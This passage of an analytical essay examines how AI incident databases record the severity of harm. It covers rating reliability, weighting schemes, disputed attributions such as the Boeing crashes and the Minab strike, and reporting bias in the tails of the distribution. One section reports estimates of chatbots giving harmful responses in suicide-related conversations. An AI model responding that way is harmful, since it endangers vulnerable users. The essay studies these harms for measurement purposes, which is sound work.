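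A high index means that incidents are concentrated at one severity level. It doesn't show which level, because the formula doesn't use the order of the rows. A type of harm would get the maximum, 0.462, whether every incident was rated catastrophic or every incident was rated negligible. In this data set, the concentration is always at the lowest level. Environmental harm gets 0.4612 because nearly every incident is rated negligible for it, and infrastructure and property come next for the same reason.

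The study's second index, which it calculates from volumes, confirms this, although it ranks the ten types in exactly the reverse order of the direct AIH scores, from environmental harm at the top to malicious content at the bottom. The distance-Gini gives the same order as the second index, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places. The order reverses because most incidents are at level 1. Moving some of them to higher levels raises the average rating and also spreads the incidents more evenly across the levels, so the direct score rises as the second index falls.

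Giudici and colleagues caution that higher index values do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity, higher prevalence, more people affected or greater importance to society, and that anyone setting priorities should also look at the AIH scores and the incidents themselves. Even so, they suggest that the five types with the highest indices may deserve closer examination. For environmental harm, that suggestion would rest on the near-absence of incidents, so the index is not a good reason to worry about AI and the environment, though there may be other good reasons.

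### How reliable the ratings are

The tracker's original pipeline, which Mylius described in 2025, calls a language model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports, identifies the harms and classifies the risk. The second rates the severity of each harm, using only the structured list of harms from the first call. Mylius withheld the reports because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. The pipeline stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating for the analysis of each incident, so a reader can trace an unexpected score to the decisions behind it.

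The only detailed test of the severity ratings against human readers is a small pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated each one for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus ratings, which the team compared with the ratings from eight language models.

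The two reviewers' independent severity ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair" agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several models agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other, which is the basis for the claim that automated ratings are comparable to human ones. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because a consensus between two people contains fewer errors than either person's own ratings and is therefore easier to match.

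Reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a kappa as low as 0.31. Suppose two people each rate 100 incidents as either negligible or higher. They agree that 92 are negligible and two are higher, and each rates three others as higher that the other person rates as negligible. They agree on 94% of the incidents, but since both choose "negligible" 95% of the time, chance alone would give about 90% agreement, and kappa is only 0.37. They agree on only two of the eight incidents that either person rated above negligible, and those are the incidents that matter for the tail of the severity distribution.

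The pilot also had little chance of testing the top of the scale. A random sample of ten incidents would have about a one in 15 chance of including any of the ten with the highest direct financial rating, though the team chose its sample to cover the tracker's seven risk domains. Repeated runs also don't always give the same result. On average across the tracker's five classification schemes, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that best matched the human consensus on severity, did so 69% of the time. The team plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database with a new model, so the next export may well have a different set of incidents at the top.

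Mengesha and colleagues found better agreement on a narrower task, in which people and a model decided whether an incident matched a specific question, such as whether an automated vehicle had injured someone. For vehicle injuries, the average kappa was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbot harms, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. They had only a few pairs of raters per topic and call the exercise a sanity check. Readers may find it easier to agree on whether an injury happened than on whether an infringement of civil rights was substantial or severe.

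Some of the disagreement comes from the reports themselves, so a better model would not remove it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* treats uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm as unavoidable in this kind of record. CSET's human annotators could label severity as unclear or unknown, but the tracker has no level for unknown severity. CSET's labels for the AI Incident Database include 19 incidents with minor harm, 12 with moderate harm, six with severe harm and 16 with unclear or unknown severity.

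Rating errors distort the counts most at severity levels with few incidents. If the pipeline gave a rating of 5 to one in 200 less severe incidents, it would produce about seven false catastrophes in a database of this size, compared with the ten observed for direct financial harm. Missed catastrophes could not offset these, because there are so few true ones to miss. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which could hide real extremes.

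The estimated exponent depends heavily on a few judgements. If reviewers moved nine of the ten top-rated financial incidents down to level 4, the exponent calculated above would rise from 0.22 to 0.36. If they moved all ten, only one point would remain, which is too few to draw the curve. Either change would affect fewer than 1% of the ratings.

The tracker's website also has a chart that sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category. This kind of summary is even more sensitive to mistakes, because a single falsely high rating can move an incident up. If one in 100 ratings were falsely high and the errors were independent, about 10% of incidents would have at least one falsely high rating among the ten direct ratings, and 26% would have one among all 30. The tracker has since added three more types of harm, which would tend to increase the share of incidents with a high maximum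 even if the incidents were no worse.

### What the weights decide

Even with perfect ratings, whether a few incidents account for most of the total severity would depend on the weight given to each level. The following table shows how much the weights matter by applying three sets of them to 1,000 invented incidents, which are concentrated at the low severity levels roughly as much as the tracker's.

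The first set of weights is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second multiplies the weight by ten at each level. The third uses the first five thresholds from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which defines six levels of harm beginning at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The ratio between levels grows at each step, which the paper justifies on the grounds that AI impacts could cascade through society. The spread of these weights is therefore an assumption about how harm escalates, made before anyone looks at the incidents.

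| Level | Incidents | Share of total harm, weights 1 to 5 | Share, tenfold steps | Share, death thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 61% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 120 | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 60 | 14% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 15 | 5% | 21% | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% | 68% | 96% |

If the weights rise in equal steps from one severity level to the next, negligible incidents account for most of the total harm and the five worst incidents for 2%. If each weight is ten times the one below, the same five account for about two thirds, and if the weights follow the death thresholds, they account for nearly all of it. The ordinary Gini index of weighted harm across incidents is 0.20 with equal steps, 0.97 with tenfold steps and 0.99 with the death thresholds.

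Vei and colleagues recommend the ordinary Gini index wherever severity is numerical, and they give the tracker's numeric ratings as an example. Using those ratings directly is the same as using the first set of weights. They would make AI harm look evenly spread, but only because no incident can score more than five times as much as a negligible one. The real ratio is far larger, since financial losses at level 5 are ten million times those at level 2.

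The weights also determine how much a disagreement between raters changes the total harm. If a second reader moved three of the five worst incidents down to level 4, the total would fall by 0.2% with equal steps, by 37% with tenfold steps and by 57% with the death thresholds. Weights that reflect the size of a catastrophe more realistically make the total depend more on the few ratings that are hardest to check.

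## What counts of deaths, people affected and money show

Deaths and dollar losses avoid the main problem with severity ratings because their scale doesn't depend on an analyst's choice of weights. Tail-fitting methods can therefore use the numbers directly. But someone still has to decide whether AI caused the harm and how many events an entry covers, and both decisions are hard for the largest entries.

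The deadliest entry with a definite count covers two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. It is listed as *Incident 3* in the AI Incident Database and as *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) in the OECD's AIM. *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database covers a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, has used dozens of sources to name the victims. *Incident 5* collects 14 years of surgical robot malfunctions, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* cites an entry about a federal investigation of fatal Tesla crashes. Two other entries may involve more deaths but don't attribute a specific number to AI. One, *Incident 1546* (2026), is about earthquake alerts that failed in Turkey in 2023. The other, described on the AI Incident Database's page on *Lavender*, is about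 Israeli targeting software in Gaza.

The largest sums of money all come from fraud and theft. The OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) covers a region, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) covers four scam networks that used a software suite called 007TG. That database also has an entry for romance scams across Arizona, and its page *Global victims targeted by scams* lists a scheme in Spain. The table also includes the North Korean cryptocurrency theft described earlier.

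| Event | Recorded size | Alleged role of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down | OECD |
| School strike in Minab, 2026 | At least 157 deaths | Military software helped choose targets in the campaign | Airwars |
| Surgical robot malfunctions, 2000–2013 | 144 deaths | Robots malfunctioned during operations | AI Incident Database |
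| Tesla Autopilot crashes | More than a dozen fatal crashes | Driver-assistance software failed | *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* |
| Israeli strikes in Gaza | No death count | Software suggested people and places to strike | AI Incident Database |
| Kahramanmaraş earthquake, 2023 | About 10 million people could have had an urgent warning; 469 did | Alert system underestimated the earthquake | AI Incident Database |
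| Scams across Asia-Pacific, 2025 | At least $88 billion | Crime syndicates used generative and agentic AI | OECD |
| North Korean cryptocurrency theft | Over $400 million | Hackers used deepfake video calls | AIM entry of November 2026 |
| Scam networks linked to 007TG, 2024–2025 | At least $75 million | Software helped with messages and translation | AI Incident Database |
| Romance scams in Arizona, 2022–2023 | Over $47 million | Scammers used AI to deceive victims | AI Incident Database |
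| Investment scam in Spain | €19 million ($20.9 million) | Deepfakes helped sell false investments | AI Incident Database |

### Disputed attributions

In the Boeing case, the software's part in the crashes is well established, but it may not have been AI. The software, called MCAS, relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor's readings were falsely high, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, which Ethiopian investigators found to be the most probable cause of the second crash. The OECD monitor counts MCAS as AI because it makes automated decisions from sensor data. By that standard, accidents involving much ordinary industrial automation are also AI incidents. In the AI Incident Database, an annotator noted that it was unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or just sophisticated rules. An annotator there also found no evidence that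 the surgical robots used AI, since surgeons guide them.

The US military used AI in the campaign that included the Minab strike, but it is unclear whether the software contributed to the hitting of a school there. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a preliminary US finding that the strike may have relied on outdated targeting data. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability*, treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which can happen with or without AI.

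The AIM has two entries for this strike, which name different AI systems. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) names Anthropic's model Claude as the reported cause of a targeting error that killed 165 to 180 civilians. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes over 175 deaths partly to Maven's recommendations. The software's justification for the Claude entry cites Anthropic's refusal to permit unrestricted military use of its models, which is a separate dispute and not evidence about the strike. The AI Incident Database's entry is more tentative, and one of its two sources is a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. All the death counts lie between 150 and 180, but AI's share of the responsibility could range from none to most.

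For Gaza, even the number of deaths is missing. In *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, Meyer (2024) raised the possibility that AI targeting explained thousands of civilian deaths, but according to the AI Incident Database, the accuracy of the targeting and the extent of human oversight remain in dispute. The most prominent number in the coverage, 37,000, comes from The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) and counts people whom Lavender at one stage marked as potential targets, not deaths.

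The number of deaths to count for the earthquake entry depends on the baseline. More than 55,000 people died, according to TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake*. Google's system estimated the first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, at 4.5 to 4.9. About half a million people therefore got a lower-level notice meant for light shaking, when an urgent warning could have given them up to 35 seconds to find safety. The failure may have caused many deaths compared with a working system, but probably none compared with no system. Under the AIID's rule against counting harm that would have happened anyway, the deaths would probably be left out, and the entry attributes none to the software. But if better alerts would have saved 1% of those who died, the failure would account for about 550 deaths, more than the two Boeing crashes.

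Nine fatal entries illustrate how much these judgements matter: Boeing, Minab, the surgical robots, the Tesla investigation (counted as 13 deaths) and five entries that each concern one suicide or overdose. Three of those five are in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup – February, March, and April 2026* (2026), and the other two are in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup – May, June, and July 2026* (2026).

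| Entries included | Total deaths | Largest value | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 665 | 346 | 52% |
| Without the surgical robots | 521 | 346 | 66% |
| Also without Minab | 364 | 346 | 95% |
| Also without Boeing | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| The same, with each Tesla crash counted separately | 18 | 1 | 6% |
| All nine, plus an assumed 5,000 deaths in Gaza | 5,665 | 5,000 | 88% |
| All nine, plus 1% of the earthquake's deaths | 1,215 | 550 | 45% |

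This is an illustration rather than an estimate of the tail, because the nine entries are hand-picked, the databases contain many other fatal cases, and the 5,000 and the 1% are invented. Still, the largest value ranges from 1 to 5,000 and its share from 6% to 95%, and better death counts would do little to narrow either range. Stricter attribution can make harm look more concentrated. Leaving out Minab, the only other very large event, raises Boeing's share from 66% to 95%. The five single deaths are also open to dispute, since most rest on allegations about what a chatbot contributed.

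Estimates of financial losses are just as sensitive to which cases are counted. Mengesha and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that victims of investment fraud in the United States reported losing $8.65 billion in 2025. Complaints that mentioned AI account for $632 million of this. But $7.28 billion came from "pig butchering", in which a fraudster gains a victim's trust before proposing a cryptocurrency investment, and the FBI associates this type of fraud with AI-generated media. The loss from AI-enabled investment fraud is therefore either $632 million or more than eleven times as much, depending on whether cases count only when the victim mentions AI.

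The 007TG entry has the same difficulty. It is based on an investigation by C4ADS. *Deceptive by Design* (2026) draws on interviews with scammers and an analysis of the tools' source code, and finds that AI lets scammers operate globally and at scale. This is good evidence that the tools help, but it doesn't show how much less the networks would have stolen without them. According to the AI Incident Database, the share of the $75 million due to 007TG is unknown.

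### What a single entry covers

The surgical robot entry combines 144 deaths from separate events, since each operation has only one patient. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, the study behind the entry, found the deaths among 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration over 14 years. The Register's *Robot surgeons kill 144 patients, hurt 1,391, malfunction 8,061 times* (2015) gives a total of about 1.7 million operations, or very roughly one reported death per 12,000. If the entry is counted as one incident, it looks almost as deadly as the Minab strike, but splitting it into 144 incidents would remove it from the tail and add many incidents to the bottom of the distribution.

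The Boeing crashes show the reverse problem, because the databases split them into entries differently. The main description in the AI Incident Database counts only the 189 people who died in the first crash. The 157 deaths in the second are in an unreviewed "variant", the database's term for a later event with the same system, causes and kind of harm. The AIM combines the two crashes but has more than one entry about them. One of these, the OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), concerns allegations that Boeing employees misled regulators and appeared four months before the entry with the death toll. Anyone who assigned the full toll to both entries would count 692 deaths instead of 346.

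*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains why better editing can't remove these problems entirely. Some reports and official investigations group accidents together without enough detail to separate them, as with the Tesla crashes. In other cases the harm has no clear boundaries. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some lost their children to foster care. The AIID counts the whole affair as one incident, but each family's experience could reasonably be counted separately.

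The right unit depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know how bad a single plane crash can be should use 189 deaths. For questions about learning by trial and error, 346 may be the better number, because it counts the deaths one design fault caused before anyone corrected it. The same reasoning doesn't justify combining the 144 surgical deaths, which involved many different malfunctions and procedures.

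Entries about fraud vary even more. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, at least seven give a sum of money in the title, from about $2,000 that one man in India lost to a cloned voice to $75 million linked to 007TG. The 007TG entry accounts for about 98% of the seven sums combined. The next largest, a loss of nearly $1 million by a senior in Ontario, makes up about 70% of the rest and is also listed on the AIID's page *Targets of scams*. Comparing these two amounts directly makes little sense, because the first is the revenue of four criminal networks over almost two years and the second is one person's loss. The Spanish scheme lies in between, with 208 victims who lost about $100,000 each on average.

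The $88 billion entry records a United Nations estimate of scam losses across a whole region as one incident, more than a thousand times the size of the 007TG entry. Some of the 007TG money may well be part of that regional total. An earlier AIM entry, the OECD's *UN: Asian Crime Syndicates Use AI and Deepfakes for Global Scam Operations* (2025), puts losses to similar syndicates at "billions". The Arizona entry's $47 million covers all online romance scams in the state, whether or not they used AI. Population totals like these are useful for estimating the overall burden of fraud, but they don't belong in a list of incident sizes, because a tail fitted to such a list would mostly reflect which agencies publish totals.

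Counts of people affected also depend on the unit. Atherton's list includes more than 8,000 Discord users whom automated moderation wrongly banned, and the earthquake alerts that about 10 million people could have received. Losing an account is a different harm from losing a few seconds' warning, so the totals are little help in judging which failure was worse. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many people had lost money in deepfake investment scams. Its total for the 21 matching AIID entries from 2025 was between 23 and 970,166.

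### Self-harm conversations with chatbots

The estimates of harmful chatbot conversations given earlier come from the same paper. In its main case study, Mengesha and colleagues work through these problems in detail. They first searched the incident databases for such conversations and then used platform data.

In the AIID, the two matching entries for 2024 each concern one suicide. The twelve for 2025 consist of six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers drew out harmful responses, and three composites. Nearly all of the 2025 harm count comes from two of the composites, OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The third, a warning from the American Psychological Association, added little. Taken literally, the counts show harm rising from two to at least 10,014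 in a year, or about 5,000-fold. The researchers' own rule is that their software should draw no conclusion about a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

The AIM gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates by hand, four of these 85 matches remained. One was a suicide in 2024, and the other three, from 2025, had a harm count of four.

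The estimate from platform data has four steps:

1. Estimate the number of users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, of whom about 18% were in the United States. Since ChatGPT received roughly three quarters of the web traffic to the main chatbots, the total for all chatbots was about 34 million US users. By December 2025 it was about 243 million.
2. Estimate the number of relevant conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 50,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end, which add up to the yearly totals given earlier, about 4 million and 12 million.
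3. Estimate the share of undesired responses. From OpenAI's evaluations of successive models, the researchers inferred about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. Multiply the conversations by the undesired share for each month and add up the months, which gives the 2.4 million undesired conversations for 2024 and 4 million for 2025.

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its former level. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is nearly right.)

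The ratio measures the improvement in OpenAI's own test results, weighted by how many people were using chatbots each month. This makes it less independent of OpenAI than it looks from the long calculation. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the undesired share, so dividing harm by exposure mostly undoes that step. If the true number of conversations were twice as high in both years, the ratio would still be 0.56.

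Those results depend on several further assumptions. The calculation treats all other chatbots as improving when ChatGPT did and by the same amount, although ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60%. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use companion apps such as Character.AI that may behave quite differently. The researchers applied the 0.15% figure, which is from late 2025, to both years and counted one conversation per user per week. OpenAI's evaluations also used "challenging" conversations, so applying the failure rates to every conversation about suicide probably overstates the harm. Models can also behave worse as a conversation gets longer, and some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

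The annual totals show only an increase between the two years, so they also hide a sharp fall within 2025. Repeating the calculation by month, and assuming steady growth in users between the published figures, gives about 130,000 undesired conversations in January 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. If OpenAI's figures apply generally, harm rose almost fivefold and then returned to its starting level, even though about seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a reversal.

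They rate their confidence as medium, and allow each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The resulting 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.18 to 1.7, so the data don't rule out that conversations became more harmful. Their model gives 58.6% weight to growing exposure with falling harm per conversation, 9.8% to both rising, and 31.6% to no clear classification. They calculated these weights as if the four estimates were independent, but the harm figures depend on the exposure figures, so some of the errors should cancel. The uncertainty about the ratio may therefore be smaller than this if OpenAI's test results are representative.

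For 2025, the harm count is four in the cleaned AIM data, 10,014 to 110,025 in the AIID and about 4 million in the platform estimate. The counts differ by up to a factor of a million, mainly because they cover different things, from people who physically harmed themselves to conversations that went badly. Even the platform estimate can't provide a severity distribution, because it counts each conversation once whether the user died or came to no harm. A severity distribution would require data on what happened to users afterwards, which OpenAI's percentages don't include.

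## How reporting bias changes the apparent distribution

Ratings and death counts describe only the harms recorded in a database, and most harms never are. These omissions can distort the severity distribution, mainly because large and small harms aren't equally likely to be recorded. The tail of the distribution in a database can therefore have a different shape from the tail for all harms.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

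Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. Two invented harms illustrate the filters. In the first, a robotaxi kills a pedestrian in San Francisco. In the second, based on an example in their paper, a bank's credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country wrongly costs two million residents of certain postcodes $200 a year each.

1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. Bystanders see the crash. A borrower sees only an interest rate, and would have to compare it with rates in other postcodes to find anything wrong.
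2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that an AI system caused the harm. The robotaxi has no driver to blame. The borrower may blame the economy.
3. Recording: someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Police and regulators open files on a death, but the bank may replace its model without ever writing down what was wrong with it.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The bank has good reasons to keep quiet, and no single borrower has lost enough to pay for a lawsuit.
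5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. This is more likely for a story in a major English-language newspaper than for one in a local paper.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A fatal crash is plainly an event, but a pattern of overcharging that lasted for years may not be.

A harm must pass all six filters to enter the database, so its chances of passing each one are multiplied together. A harm with a 90% chance at each filter enters 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a harm with a 50% chance at each.

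The overcharging costs $400 million a year, about as much as the North Korean cryptocurrency theft, but it might well never appear in any database. The size of a harm is the total loss across everyone affected, while the early filters depend mostly on how much each person loses and how suddenly. When a large loss is spread over millions of people, each of them may have little reason to complain.

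Secrecy can hide large harms too. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism-related incidents, which governments may suppress to protect national security. Companies also rarely volunteer information. The AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had such a response.

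Harms without a clear starting point are likely to fall outside an incident database's scope. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, both of which define an incident as a single event. They warn that harms building up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking or damage to the climate, are unlikely to appear in either database.

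Incident databases do record some diffuse harms, though often late. Atherton's list of 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 includes one dated June 2022, in which pricing software allegedly helped petrol stations in California coordinate their prices. Only five of the 148 are in Atherton's group for economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, compared with 27 in the group for scams and impersonation.

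### What selection does to the tail

The effect on the tail depends on how the inclusion probability changes with size. Let f(x) be the true density of harms of size x (roughly, how common harms of about that size are), and let π(x) be the probability that a harm of size x gets into the database. The density in the database is then

g(x) = π(x) f(x) / ∫ π(t) f(t) dt

where the integral only rescales the result so that the shares add up to one.

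For a Pareto tail, f(x) is proportional to x^(−α−1). If π(x) grows in proportion to x^β, then g(x) is proportional to x^(−(α−β)−1). This is also a Pareto tail, so the bias can't be detected from the shape of the curve. Its exponent is α − β rather than α, which makes the tail look heavier than it is.

Small effects at each filter can combine to produce a large β. If β is 0.5, a harm 100 times as large as another is 10 times as likely to enter the database. If six filters contribute equally, the larger harm only has to be about 1.5 times as likely to pass each one.

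A probability can't exceed 1, so π must eventually level off. Above the size at which π becomes constant, the database shows the true exponent, whether or not every harm gets an entry. For example, a database that included half of the harms at every size above some threshold would undercount them but still give the right exponent.

Suppose the world produces 10,000 harms of size 1 or more, with α = 1.5. A database includes a harm of size x with probability 0.1√x, so it contains one in ten of the smallest harms and all those of size 100 or more. Reporting of smaller harms then improves, and the probability rises to 0.2√x, which reaches 1 at a size of 25. The table gives the expected results.

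| | All harms | Database, π = 0.1√x up to 1 | Database, π = 0.2√x up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harms | 10,000 | 1,495 | 2,960 |
| Larger than 10 | 316 | 145 | 260 |
| Larger than 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share larger than 100 | 0.1% | 0.67% | 0.34% |
| Average size | 3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Part of total harm due to those larger than 100 | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Exponent fitted to all the harms | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

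In the first database, the ten largest harms account for 30% of the total, three times their true share. The fitted exponent of 1.02 is close to the point at which the mean becomes infinite, though the true mean is only 3. With 1,495 entries, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.97 to 1.07, so the analyst would be confident in a wrong estimate. More entries of the same kind would narrow the interval but not correct the estimate.

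Better reporting then halves the recorded share of harms above 100, from 0.67% to 0.34%, although the underlying incidents are the same. Anyone who mistook the two databases for successive years might credit safety measures with the fall. Conversely, if editors lost interest in small cases, the share of large ones would rise, and a reader might wrongly conclude that incidents were becoming more severe.

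Incomplete reporting can also look like a limit on damage. In the example's first database, the exponent is 1 for harms below 100 and 1.5 for harms above it, so the largest harms are rarer than extrapolating from the smaller ones would predict. A real limit would have the same effect, so before treating such a change in exponent as a sign of one, an analyst would need to rule out that it marks the size at which reporting becomes complete.

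For diffuse or secret harms, π may fall with size, perhaps because the largest harms are spread over the most people or covered by the strictest secrecy. If π equals 1/√x, the database would contain 7,500 of the 10,000 harms but, on average, fewer than one of the ten largest. Its exponent would be 2 instead of 1.5, so the tail would look thinner than it is. The common suspicion that news-based databases exaggerate the tail is reasonable for crashes and attacks, but these databases may understate it for harms like the bank's overcharging.

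An observed exponent of 1 is consistent with α = 1 and reporting that does not depend on size, with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, or with α = 2 and β = 1. In the first case, the mean is infinite. In the second, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. In the third, the mean is 2 and the variance is only just infinite. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the database.

### Duplicates, prolific submitters and research drives

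Duplicates can distort the tail even where reporting is complete. The formula still works if π stands for the average number of entries per harm, which can be greater than 1. In the first database above, suppose each of the ten largest harms had three entries because it led to a trial and an official inquiry. The database would then have 30 entries above 100 out of 1,515, or 2%, which is twenty times the true share.

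The OECD acknowledges that the AIM is prone to splitting one incident into several entries because of its four-day limit on adding articles to an entry. The problem is probably worst for large harms, which stay in the news longest. Richards and colleagues found between one and 58 reports per incident in the AIID, where editors attach new reports to old incidents by hand. In the AIM, similar coverage could become several entries. Duplicates and composite stories made up most of the AIM matches in the self-harm study.

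The four-day limit may also affect the recorded size of a harm. The AIM's software rates severity when it adds an entry, so the rating reflects early coverage. If a death toll rises from two to twenty over the following month, the original entry may still describe two deaths, while a later article reporting twenty becomes a new entry.

Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AIID as of May 2024, and Atherton alone had submitted 149 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). The range of news sources was also narrow, and American and British outlets such as The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the most common. According to Richards and colleagues, most submitters send in a single report, and the most prolific ones are or were editors of the database. These few people therefore have a large influence on π through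 what they read and which languages they search in.

The clearest example is Atherton's 2026 search of local news coverage in Kosovo. Prompted by reports of manipulated media around an election there, Atherton worked backwards in time and collected incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July are from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Nearly all are fake political videos or images, and none of the titles mentions a death. These additions alone made the share of fatal incidents in the batch about a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been.

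Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country. The search was still worthwhile because it recovered harms that had been reported but not captured in the database. Atherton had already searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites from February to April, and added fake medical advertisements from 2024 and a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. The aim was to fill gaps in coverage, not to draw a representative sample. Filling the gaps in one country makes the database more complete but can make comparisons with other countries, or with earlier years, less fair.

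Researchers make further selections when they choose their sources. Li and colleagues left out the AIM because software selects its entries and because it defines incidents more broadly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm to children, took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the AIM and 47 from the AIID. A severity distribution estimated from all 1,331 would mostly describe the AIM's entries.

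People coding incidents also have to decide how to rate a harm when the reports don't include enough information to tell how bad it was. Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been a mistake. This is sensible for listing possible types of harm, but in a severity distribution it would overstate the severity of the incidents with the least information. Jiao and colleagues instead flagged such cases, which at least lets others remove them, although their two coders agreed only moderately on which cases to flag (a kappa of 0.58).

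Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons between two periods are more robust than absolute counts because a stable bias cancels out. This is correct if π is stable. If a database contains 10% of small harms in both years, twice as many entries means twice as many harms. But π may change when the classification method does. The AIM replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024, and the OECD then began reclassifying the earlier entries. The interests of the press change as well. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. The OECD also reports on the AIM's front page that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

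### Using only the harms that reporters can't miss

The simplest correction is to discard every loss below the threshold at which reporting becomes complete and fit the tail to the rest. The fit uses a truncated likelihood, which is the probability of each loss given that it exceeds the threshold. For a Pareto tail, maximizing this likelihood gives the Hill estimator described earlier, with the threshold chosen for complete reporting rather than for how well the tail fits.

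A higher threshold leaves a much smaller sample. In the first database, a threshold of 10 leaves 145 harms and gives a fitted exponent of about 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.93 to 1.30, which still excludes the true value of 1.5. A threshold of 100 removes the bias but leaves only ten harms, and the interval widens to about 0.6 to 2.4. The analyst also has to know that 100 is the right threshold, which can't be determined from ten harms.

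For AI incidents, every harm above such a threshold would have to pass all six filters. A plane crash that kills 200 people is practically certain to be detected, but its attribution to AI can still be disputed. People still disagree about whether the Boeing crashes and the Minab strike were AI incidents, and a higher death toll would not have settled either case. Completeness is easier to defend within a narrow category, such as fatal crashes of driverless vehicles, but that leaves even fewer events to fit.

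Another version keeps all the data and puts π into the likelihood, so each harm contributes π(x)f(x) divided by the integral of πf. With the correct π, this recovers the true exponent from all 1,495 entries. But where π follows a power of x, the data determine only α − β. If the analyst assumes that β is 0.2 when it is 0.5, the estimate of α will be too low by about 0.3, however large the database. The method is useful for testing how much the assumption about β matters, but it can't replace evidence about β.

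### Allowing for late entries

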